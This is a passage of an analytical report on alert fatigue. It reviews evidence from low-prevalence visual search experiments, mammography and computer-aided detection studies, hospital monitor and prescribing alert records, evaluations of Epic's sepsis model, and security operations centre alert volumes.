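Existing experiments only hint at whether fatigue or inference explains how people respond to unreliable alerts. Getty and colleagues observed near-optimal strategies, which look like inference. The students in the digit experiment didn't check less in the second block of 80 pictures than in the first, so they showed no sign of fatigue, but viewing 160 pictures takes only a small fraction of a working week. In the driving study, the two groups with imperfect systems heard the same number of alarms with the same PPV, so neither the amount of exposure nor an inference from overall PPV can explain the difference between them. Random alarms may have produced a more general distrust, neither fatigue nor sound inference, that persisted even when an alarm came with a visible hazard.

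Much of this evidence comes from experiments on students, in sessions lasting from under half an hour to a few hours. The students had little at stake compared with a security guard or a pilot, and dangerous events came far more often than they would at work. In the cockpit experiments, a new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds, and about half were on a collision course. Making real events rare would make the sessions too long. With a PPV of 1%, a participant would need about 2,000 alerts to see 20 real ones, which would take almost 17 hours at 30 seconds each.

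## Experiments on searching for targets that rarely appear

Experiments on visual search can use much rarer events, because participants often need only a few seconds to judge each image. They look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, and press one of two keys to report whether it is there. When few of the images contain a target, people miss a larger share of the targets. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

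Reviewing alerts is a similar task. Staff who open flagged cargo boxes are searching them for bombs, and the share of flagged boxes that contain one is the scanner's PPV. The prevalence the reviewer faces is therefore the PPV, not the base rate. If people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, false alarms both take up review time and cause reviewers to miss more of the bombs in flagged boxes.

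### The same targets at high and low prevalence

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. When tools were rare, people also decided much more quickly that a display contained none.

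About three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, had radiologists at an urban hospital read the same 100 mammograms at two levels of prevalence. Half of the mammograms showed a cancer, and the other half came from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years.

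Over nine months, the researchers inserted these mammograms into the hospital's normal screening work under fictitious names. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising an inserted case as unusual. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

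| | In the clinic, about 1% prevalence | In the test, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false positives was not. The radiologists in the clinic missed 15 cancers. All six radiologists in the test found seven of these, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of the six, so the cancers were visible.

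The test differed from the clinic in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient would be affected. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, which would make the true effect of prevalence larger than the measured one. But a radiologist in a test can call a doubtful mammogram abnormal without sending a healthy woman for more tests, and that alone could reduce misses and increase false positives. The researchers had no good way to separate these explanations, because radiologists would have noticed if half of their real patients had cancer, and a laboratory test with 50 cancers at 1% prevalence would need 5,000 mammograms.

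### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) attributed misses of rare targets to response errors. Someone who has pressed "absent" many times in a row may press it again before registering that a target is there. When participants could correct their last response, they caught many of these mistakes. But such errors don't explain all the misses. In later experiments, the chance to correct helped mainly in easy searches. In more difficult ones, people still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

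Another explanation is that people stop looking too soon. In one eye-tracking study, participants searching for rare targets made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target. A third possibility is that people look at the target but demand stronger evidence before they say "yes". Wolfe and Van Wert combined these two explanations in a model with one threshold for ending a search and another for identifying an item as the target.

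A stricter identification threshold can be reasonable when targets are rare. Suppose a person has a miss rate and a false-positive rate of 7% when half the images contain a target, which gives a d′ of about 3. To be right as often as possible at a prevalence of 1%, this person would have to be strict enough to miss about 53% of targets. The participants who looked for tools missed 30%, so they may have adjusted less than they needed to for maximum accuracy. But maximum accuracy is a poor goal for cargo or cancer screening, where a miss does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

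Low prevalence might also reduce discriminability, making people worse at telling targets from harmless items. The mammogram study offers some evidence of this, since its figures give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the test. If only the threshold had changed, readers who missed 30% of cancers in the clinic should have had a false-positive rate of about 10% there, not 20%. But the 20% is only 10 of 50 mammograms, so chance could explain much of the gap. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, also interpret these data as a fall in d′, and they cite similar findings from cervical cancer screening and from newly trained airport screeners.

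Stopping a search too soon is hard to distinguish from a loss of discriminability. A person who stops before looking at the target has no evidence about it, so hits fall even if they recognise targets as well as ever. The cause of the misses matters to an employer because more time per item could help someone who stops early, whereas someone with too strict a threshold needs a reason to say "yes" more often.

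### The size of the threshold shift

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. People adopted a stricter threshold for reporting a target when targets were rare, with an average shift of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). These are standard deviations of the differences between participants, so the number doesn't translate directly into extra misses.

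The average change in discriminability was only 0.13 standard deviations, and its confidence interval included zero. But Caruso and colleagues expect the effect of low prevalence in individual studies to range from a moderate gain in discriminability to a large loss. Their analysis shows that the threshold usually shifts, and that discriminability may also fall in some tasks. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

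The average threshold shift may be an overestimate. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. The researchers also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because of missing data. Even so, such a large average shift is unlikely to be entirely an artefact.

The shift was nearly one standard deviation larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right. At low prevalence, most of this feedback confirms that a target was absent, which probably teaches people to expect very few targets. In a study of road hazards, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when drivers received feedback. Without feedback, people sometimes shift in the opposite direction. In experiments where people classified items one at a time, they began to count more borderline items as members of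 a category when it became rare.

This complicates the case for telling reviewers how their alerts turned out. Outcomes help a reviewer learn the PPV, but a long run of confirmed false alarms may make the reviewer stricter. A summary after each batch might avoid this. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of such summaries, though all six comparisons came from one publication. Withholding feedback doesn't look like a dependable remedy either. Radiologists seldom learn right away whether they have missed a cancer, yet they still missed far more in the clinic than in the test.

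### When a machine marks suspicious spots

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a medical image for a person to inspect. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested it with students who had learned to recognise a few cancers that the experimenter pasted onto healthy mammograms. Each of the two experiments had 20 students, and every student read 1,000 mammograms under each of two arrangements. 10% of the mammograms contained a cancer.

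| | 100 mammograms with cancer | 900 without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Mark on the cancer | 60 | not applicable |
| Mark in the wrong place | 20 | 225 |
| No mark | 20 | 675 |

A marked mammogram therefore had a 26% chance of containing a cancer, and an unmarked one had a 3% chance. Students missed the fewest cancers when the mark was correct, more when it was in the wrong place, and the most when there was no mark. False marks on healthy mammograms also led them to report more cancers that weren't there.

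In earlier experiments, Kunar and her colleagues included a condition without any aid. Correct marks helped people compared with having no aid, but people missed many more cancers when the aid failed to mark them correctly. She attributes these extra misses to over-reliance, meaning that people depended on the marks instead of searching for themselves.

Kunar was mainly interested in when the marks should appear. In the automatic arrangement, they appeared with the mammogram. In the interactive arrangement, students answered first and could then ask to see the marks, which they did on only 34% of trials. In the confirm arrangement, students also answered first, but then always saw the marks and answered again.

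| | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: automatic | 26% | 30% |
| Experiment 1: interactive | 32% | 17% |
| Experiment 2: automatic | 29% | No reliable difference from confirm |
| Experiment 2: confirm | 21% | No reliable difference from automatic |

The confirm arrangement looks best overall, but when the mark was correct, students missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% when marks appeared automatically. Kunar suggests that some students stuck to their first answer even after the software had marked the cancer. The confirm arrangement did better mainly on mammograms with a mark in the wrong place. Students spent only about half a second on the second look, so they probably didn't search again. More likely, they took the mark as a sign that they had missed something and changed their answer to "present" without finding the cancer. This counted as a success because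 they never had to point to the cancer.

The results for correct and misplaced marks are the most relevant to alert review, because a reviewer who sees only flagged items never sees a cancer that the software left unmarked. Kunar's figures for the automatic arrangement in her second experiment imply that students missed around 40% or more of the cancers that the software had marked wrongly or not at all. An alert can similarly flag the right item for the wrong reason. If a scanner outlines a harmless radio in a bag that also contains a bomb, a reviewer who checks only the radio could miss the bomb.

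### Attempts to reduce the misses

In 2007 Wolfe's group tried seven ways to counter the low-prevalence effect, including making people respond more slowly and adding a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one increased the detection of rare targets. In that method, the researchers took 1,000 X-ray images of bags, 2% of which contained targets, and inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained targets. They gave feedback during the bursts. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they raised more false alarms.

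Later experiments have spread known targets through the work instead of grouping them in bursts. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added images with known targets to a search for letters. Chen and Howe tested a similar method as a replacement for double reading, in which two people read each image and a third settles disagreements. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, left the images unchanged and tried to change how hard people worked.

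| Method | Task and prevalence | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts of common targets (Wolfe's group, 2007) | X-ray bags, 2% | Fell | Rose |
| Scattered known targets (Becker and colleagues) | Letters, 10% per target | Fell | No clear change, about 2% or less |
| Known targets, one reader instead of two (Chen and Howe) | Letters, 4% | Probably fell | Probably rose |
| The same (Chen and Howe) | Simulated tumours, 4% | Probably fell | Nearly tripled, to about 20% |
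| False report of many misses (Kunar and colleagues) | Mammograms, 4% | Fell | Rose |
| False report of many misses and false alarms (Kunar and colleagues) | Mammograms, 4% | No clear change | Rose |
| Signed pledge to search carefully (Kunar and colleagues) | Letters, 4% | Fell | No clear change |
| The same pledge (Kunar and colleagues) | Mammograms, 4% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Message stressing medical importance (Kunar and colleagues) | Mammograms, 4% | Fell | No clear change |

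Becker and colleagues ran four experiments on adding known targets, called probes, to a visual search. In the first, 102 students searched 250 displays for a T among Ls, and 25 displays contained one. Students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 probes, either scattered or in a block that was half targets. In a later experiment with two possible targets, T and O, the hit rate rose from 69% to 74%. Feedback on the probes improved performance but wasn't essential, which suggests that probes work largely by making targets seem more common.

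When every probe was a T, students became better at finding real Ts but not Os. This may be because the probes changed where students looked. In an eye-tracking experiment where most probes contained the same letter, students tended to look first at items that resembled that letter. They looked at the target more often, but were no better at recognising it when they did. A security team that inserted only known password attacks into its queue might therefore become no better at spotting data theft.

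Chen and Howe's experiments show why the increase in false alarms varies so much. Adding known targets raised the overall prevalence from 4% to 44%. In the letter task, there was weak evidence that d′ was higher with known targets than under double reading. In the other task, people had to tell a fuzzy disc, which stood for a malignant tumour, from a background that could look similar. Known targets made them readier to say "present", but they also responded to the background more often, so d′ didn't improve. Chen and Howe decided they couldn't recommend a clinical trial. They compared known targets with double reading, so their results don't rule out a benefit for a single reader.

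A T is easy to confirm once someone looks at it, so a person can search harder for Ts without raising many false alarms. Alerts are probably more like the fuzzy discs, because the detector has already removed the items that look clearly harmless.

Airports already insert known targets through Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require. It adds pictures of guns or explosives to the X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have found one. It is used mainly to train screeners and check their performance. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that didn't. They also note that the system's performance data are classified, which makes it hard to tell whether operators have chosen the best settings.

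The motivational methods are cheaper, but there is less evidence for them. Kunar and colleagues tested 20 students per condition and showed each student only 20 targets. False criticism shifted the threshold, and an employer couldn't keep up the deception for long anyway. Telling students they were doing well had no clear effect. The message about medical importance is more promising, since it reduced misses without a detectable increase in false alarms. But radiologists have more reason to care about real cancers than students have to care about simulated ones, so the message might add little in a clinic. Pay could be another incentive. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, although prevalence had a stronger influence than reward.

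### From images to alerts

Most of the low-prevalence conditions in Caruso and colleagues' analysis had a prevalence between 2% and 5%. That is very high for a base rate in security work but plausible for a PPV, so the experiments resemble reviewing alerts more than inspecting every item. They are much less informative about a queue like that of the d′ = 3 detector in the workload example, where 0.2% of alerts are real.

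It isn't clear how much worse people become when prevalence falls below 1%. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shift grew roughly linearly with the difference in prevalence. Going from 1% to 0.1% changes that difference by less than one percentage point, so this predicts almost no further shift. But data from a game suggest that people do get worse at finding very rare items. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied a very large number of searches in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The figures compare different items, so some of the rarest may also have been harder to see. They also concern the frequency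 of each kind of item, not of illegal items as a whole, so a reviewer could have the same difficulty with an unusual type of attack even in a queue with a respectable PPV.

People also examine alerts differently from these images. A fraud analyst may spend five minutes on an alert and can call the customer, whereas the letter searches usually took a few seconds. Extra evidence should make a strict threshold less harmful, because a strong case will still meet it. But an analyst can also close an alert before calling the customer. The threshold shift probably occurs in alert review too, since it appears with letters, bags and medical images, and in professionals as well as novices. The miss rates are less likely to carry over because they depend heavily on the task.

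Inserting known targets, or probes, into an alert queue could add a lot of work. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, probes raised the prevalence from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in a queue of 1,000 alerts with a PPV of 1%, an employer would have to insert 320 realistic fake events, which adds about a third to the work. Inserting fewer might also help, and would at least let the employer measure the reviewers' hit rate, which is otherwise hard to know.

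A stricter detector raises the prevalence that reviewers face without adding work. For the detector with a d′ of 4, lowering the machine's hit rate from 90% to 80% raises PPV from 2.7% to about 9%. Suppose reviewers miss rare events as often as the people who searched for tools did. Interpolating between the results at 1% and 10% prevalence gives a miss rate of about 24% at the 90% setting and 17% at the 80% setting. The machine and reviewers together would then catch about 68% and 67% of real events, respectively, but the stricter setting would need only about a quarter of the review time. The interpolation is only a guess about how reviewers would behave, and an owner could check it by inserting the same known events at both settings.

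## Alarm and alert records from hospitals

Most of the experiments lasted a few hours and used tasks that researchers had designed. Hospital computers record alerts over months or years of ordinary work, so researchers can count the alerts, check how many were correct and sometimes see how staff responded. Because these alerts were not randomly assigned, it is harder to tell why staff responded as they did.

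### Bedside monitors

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored every alarm from the monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

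Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 audible alarms for six kinds of disturbed heart rhythm. They mostly used the electrical trace of the heartbeat, along with blood pressure and oxygen readings where these helped. In a test on 300 alarms, pairs of researchers agreed 95% of the time on whether an alarm was true. They judged 88.8% of all the alarms false, so the PPV was about 11%. The paper misleadingly calls the 88.8% figure the "false positive rate".

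| Alarm | Meaning | Alarms | Real | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Heart quivers instead of pumping | 158 | 107 | 68% |
| Asystole | No heartbeat for 5 to 6 seconds | 792 | 260 | 33% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Run of fast beats that start in the lower chambers | 3,861 | 502 | 13% |
| Pause | No heartbeat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 272 | 12% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Similar run at a moderate rate | 4,361 | 224 | 5% |
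| Ventricular bradycardia | Similar run at a slow rate | 1,260 | 40 | 3% |

The first three alarms in the table share the same "crisis" tone of three beeps. A nurse who hears it from across the room can't tell a ventricular fibrillation alarm, which is usually real, from a ventricular tachycardia alarm, which usually isn't. About 18% of all the alarms with this tone were real.

One patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. This patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the monitor's leads (its different electrical views of the heart), so the monitor often failed to count beats. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too, so the high rate of false alarms doesn't depend on one unusual case. But the checked alarms were only about 3% of the audible ones, and nobody measured the PPV of the many alarms for breathing, oxygen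 or blood pressure.

Rare events only partly explain the low PPV. In 91% of the false asystole alarms, a heartbeat was visible in at least one of the seven leads, so software that used all of them could have avoided most of these errors. Poor signal quality affected only 9% of the false alarms.

Alarm counts also vary a lot between hospitals. Drew and colleagues compare their results with an older database, in which monitors from another manufacturer raised 48 alarms per bed per day. All the patients in that database had a pressure sensor in an artery. Such patients are usually sedated and move less, so activities such as toothbrushing set off fewer alarms.

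### Correct alarms that need no action

An alarm is false if the event it signals did not happen. It is non-actionable if the event happened but requires no action from staff. Both are equally disruptive for a nurse, but they have different causes.

The PPV of the ventricular tachycardia alarms is 13% if the event is ventricular tachycardia, but about 0.3% if the event is ventricular tachycardia that needs treatment. Of the 502 real alarms, 334 came from a patient whose implanted device ended each episode automatically. Only 12 of the other 168 alarms were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which treatment guidelines recommend that hospital staff step in.

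Those 12 episodes were all life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. A nurse who assumed from experience that these alarms never required treatment would have been right more than 300 times for each alarm that did. Drew and colleagues considered delaying every alarm by 30 seconds too long a wait for patients in cardiac arrest. They preferred a 10-second delay, which would have removed 85% of the real but mostly harmless alarms.

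Some alarms were correct but repeated thousands of times. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and a heart rate that hovered around the default upper limit of 130 beats a minute. Over a six-day stay, the monitor raised 15,296 alarms for the rhythm and 15,433 for the heart rate, or about 211 an hour. The nurse did not raise the heart rate limit or silence the rhythm alarm, although both were possible.

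An alarm can also become non-actionable when medical knowledge changes. Doctors once used drugs to treat premature ventricular contractions, which are early extra heartbeats, because they thought the beats led to more dangerous rhythms. Manufacturers designed alarms to find patients for this treatment. In 1989 a large trial linked the drugs to more deaths than a placebo. A quarter of a century later, monitors at the San Francisco hospital still raised 854,901 of these alarms, a third of the total, although the hospital had made them silent.

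Even a perfect detector would raise non-actionable alarms, which are correct but require no response. Published figures often combine them with false alarms. For instance, the review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that as many as 85–99% of alarms are "false or clinically insignificant". A hospital that wanted to reduce its alarms would need to know how many were of each kind, since better software would help with false alarms and new settings would help with non-actionable ones.

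The San Francisco study gives that breakdown for a few arrhythmias but has no data on how nurses responded. Drew and colleagues found it unsurprising that staff ignore alarms when only one in ten is real, but they inferred this from the PPV and did not observe it. They checked only the moments when an alarm went off, so the study can't show how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

### Overridden prescribing alerts

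Prescribing software records a response to each alert, because the doctor has to accept or override it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a review in which override rates ranged from 49% to 96%. At the primary care clinics they studied, clinicians accepted less than 1% of alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

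Doctors with the same override rate can make very different decisions. If 50 of every 1,000 alerts should lead to a change in the prescription, a doctor who accepts exactly those 50 has an override rate of 95%. A doctor who accepts 50 alerts at random has the same override rate but dismisses about 47 of the 50 that mattered.

Someone has to read the patients' records and judge each override to distinguish between these two doctors. Ancker and colleagues describe a study in which experts did this for alerts about interactions with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time. This is more worrying than a high override rate because it links unimportant alerts to errors on important ones. But it is only an association, and patients who set off many alerts at once may also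 be harder to treat.

When doctors override an alert, they often have good reasons that the software can't detect. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) describes an alert to continue heparin, another drug that prevents clots, two days after heart surgery. This would normally be sensible advice, but the patient had gone back into surgery because of persistent bleeding, and only the written progress notes mentioned it.

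The heparin alert came from software that learned from past cases instead of following rules written by experts. It estimated how likely doctors were to order a given test or drug for a patient in a given condition, and flagged unusual decisions. Fifteen doctors, in groups of three, judged 222 of its alerts on patients who had had heart surgery. An alert counted as true if at least two of the three doctors found it useful. By that standard, 55% of the alerts were true, ranging from 25% of the weakest alerts to 66% of the strongest.

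The doctors often disagreed, however. Within the groups, pairs of doctors gave the same answer for 59% to 80% of alerts, and Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.60. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The nurse researchers who checked heart alarms in San Francisco had a kappa of 0.86. They were deciding whether a heart rhythm had occurred, which is largely a matter of fact, whereas the doctors were deciding whether a colleague would want to be interrupted. The PPV of such alerts therefore depends partly on who judges them, as would any estimate of how many overrides were appropriate.

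Hauskrecht and colleagues compare their results favourably with the high override rates of existing software. This comparison assumes that an overridden alert is roughly the same as a false one, but busy doctors may also override useful alerts. They also deliberately chose more of the stronger alerts for the test, and their reviewers read old cases outside the normal working day. The rise in usefulness with alert strength is therefore more convincing than the overall figure of 55%.

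### Overload and repetition

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people have too much information to pick out the alerts that matter. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The remedies differ, since an overloaded doctor needs fewer useless alerts, while a desensitised one might respond if an old alert appeared in a new format.

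One study used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. The records covered about 326,000 drug alerts and nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. The clinicians accepted so few drug alerts that acceptance had little room to fall, and most of the clear results come from the reminders.

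| Possible cause | Association with acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| More patients or visits per year | None found |
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Repeats make up five percentage points more of the reminders | 10% lower |
| More time since the reminder was introduced | No consistent decline |

About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received the same reminder for the same patient that year. Ancker and colleagues consider most repeats uninformative and conclude that the results fit overload better than desensitisation.

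Clinicians may simply have time for a fixed amount of extra care at each visit, however many reminders the software displays. This would be a simpler explanation for the 30% fall than fatigue. The fall is relative, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit would be expected to accept 14% when there are four. The number of accepted reminders per visit would hardly change, going from 0.60 to 0.56.

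Low acceptance may be partly a cause of repeated reminders, not only a result of them. If a clinician dismisses a reminder about a vaccine, the vaccine is still due, so the reminder will probably come back at the next visit. Clinicians who accept few reminders would therefore receive more repeats. The records do show that clinicians tend to stick to a decision. They overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.

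Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which also doesn't fit the overload explanation well. The researchers suggest that patients who take many drugs may explain this. The finding that workload had no effect is also limited, because the number of patients a clinician sees in a year is a poor measure of how rushed any one visit is.

The evidence against desensitisation comes from only six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine. But the clinics had used the software since 2003, and the clinicians may have grown used to reminders in general long before these six appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35%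 over 36 weeks. Desensitisation may therefore occur with some alerts and not others.

Interviews with hospital staff suggest that timing is also a cause. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians typically said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. Most of the reminders in the New York clinics appeared at that moment. Some interviewees said useless alerts caused them less fatigue because they had stopped relying on them.

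Other researchers mostly agree that large numbers of alerts do harm. Of the 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors in the review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In some studies, staff ignored alarms or deliberately switched them off. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers generally accept that more alarms cause more fatigue, but they lack evidence of how large the effect is and have not agreed on how to measure fatigue.

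Alert records are also poor evidence about the cause of any particular mistake. A record might show that a doctor dismissed an important warfarin alert just after 20 trivial ones, but not whether the doctor would have accepted it if it had appeared alone. Researchers can estimate how the number of alerts affects a group of doctors by changing that number and comparing the results, as trials of alarm reduction do.

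### Predicting sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a medical records software company, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the first version, released in 2018, before outside researchers had properly tested it.

In 2021 a University of Michigan team published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays. An editorial by Habib (2021) reports that the model had a hit rate of 33%, a false-positive rate of 17% and a PPV of 12%. The hit and false-positive rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.5. The AUC was 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

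Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff would have to evaluate 15 patients to find one with sepsis if the model alerted once per patient, and 109 if staff responded every time the score passed the threshold and looked for sepsis in the next four hours. A PPV of 12% implies about eight flagged stays per case, so the count of 15 must come from a different way of matching alerts to cases. The model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, but 60% of them received timely antibiotics.

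Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when. He considered that definition too imprecise to help hospitals or patients.

HealthITAnalytics describes a later evaluation in which the model's AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, once the researchers excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the sepsis. They suspected that some of the model's data reflected the clinicians' own suspicions. The first version, for example, used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so an alert triggered by an order can count as a hit without telling the doctor anything new.

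Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own past patients. The study compared the two versions at thresholds that gave a hit rate of 60%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested the unadjusted second version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston.

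| Where | Version | AUC | Hit rate | PPV per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Boston area, 2024 | 2 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The second version was better than the first in all four systems. Its d′ was still only about 1.2 to 2.0.

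The same product can have a higher PPV in a place where the base rate is lower. In the patients Wong and colleagues analysed, 4.1% in Michigan developed sepsis, compared with 1.8% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. But the PPV was 13% in Michigan and 20% at MetroHealth, because the false-positive rate was 17% in Michigan and 4% at MetroHealth. With MetroHealth's false-positive rate, Michigan's PPV would have been about 39%. The researchers think the model works less well in specialist centres, where patients have more complex illnesses and sepsis often develops later in the stay. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar pattern for the first version.

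A PPV per patient understates the number of alerts, since one patient can set off many. In the Boston study, there were 6 false alerts for every true one when each patient counted once. When Tuttle and colleagues checked the scores every hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The per-patient method uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, a period that staff can't identify in advance. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that developed in the next 12 hours.

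Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first one. With an eight-hour mute, the AUC in the Boston study fell to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alerts, which were common in patients who later developed sepsis, muted the later alerts that would have been useful.

### Cases that the figures leave out

The hit rates for the second version exclude some of the patients who most needed an alert. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. The model could not have warned staff about them, so its 60% hit rate on the remaining cases means it caught about 42% of all cases.

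Staff behaviour also affects which patients count as having sepsis. The definition that Wong and colleagues used requires signs of organ damage, a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, so the patient could meet the definition partly because of the alert. This would make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers found no clear change in sepsis rates after they introduced the second version, which suggests the effect was small. The Boston study avoided the problem because the hospitals ran the model without showing its scores to staff.

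Neither study can identify patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated. If the model raised no alert for such a patient, the case counts as a correct rejection instead of a miss. If the model raised an alert and the staff ignored it, the alert counts as a false alarm.

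## Alert records from security and fraud teams

Security and fraud teams keep records of millions of alerts but often can't tell which were real. A security team may never learn that someone broke in, and a bank may never learn that a customer laundered money. Hospital staff, by comparison, can usually establish whether a patient had sepsis, even if the definition is imperfect.

### How a security operations centre works

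Many organisations run a security operations centre to watch for intruders, or hire a company that runs one. Detection tools monitor network traffic, servers and laptops, and raise an alert when activity matches a rule or a statistical model classifies it as unusual. Central software gathers the alerts and can combine related ones into a single item in the analysts' queue.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of analyst. Junior analysts review each alert first and either close it or escalate it. More senior analysts investigate the escalated alerts, and the most senior do forensic work and hunt for intruders that no alert has revealed. If a junior analyst closes an alert about a real attack, it normally goes no further. If the detector, the junior analyst and the investigator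 each catch 90% of the attacks that reach them, the centre responds to 73% of all attacks.

Analysts also face conflicting pressures over where to set their own thresholds for escalating an alert. Managers who count closed alerts encourage quick dismissals, but at companies that monitor other firms' networks, the problem is that analysts escalate too many. An engineer at one of these companies told researchers that analysts pass a lot of alerts on to customers because they are afraid of leaving one out.

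*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules create significantly more work for analysts when the rules don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones or don't limit repeated alerts.

### Three attacks in 14 million alerts

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 119 publications on screening security alerts and found that few of the proposed tools had been tested in working centres. They cite measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks, which they consider consistent with Axelsson's argument about base rates.

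The figure comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Nine staff protect the center's network, which has more than 17,000 active users. Parts of the network accept connections from anywhere in the world so that researchers elsewhere can use its computers.

Zeek, a program that monitors network traffic, raised 14.4 million alerts on 578 days between December 2020 and July 2022. Yang and colleagues counted each alert separately and sorted the alerts by cause.

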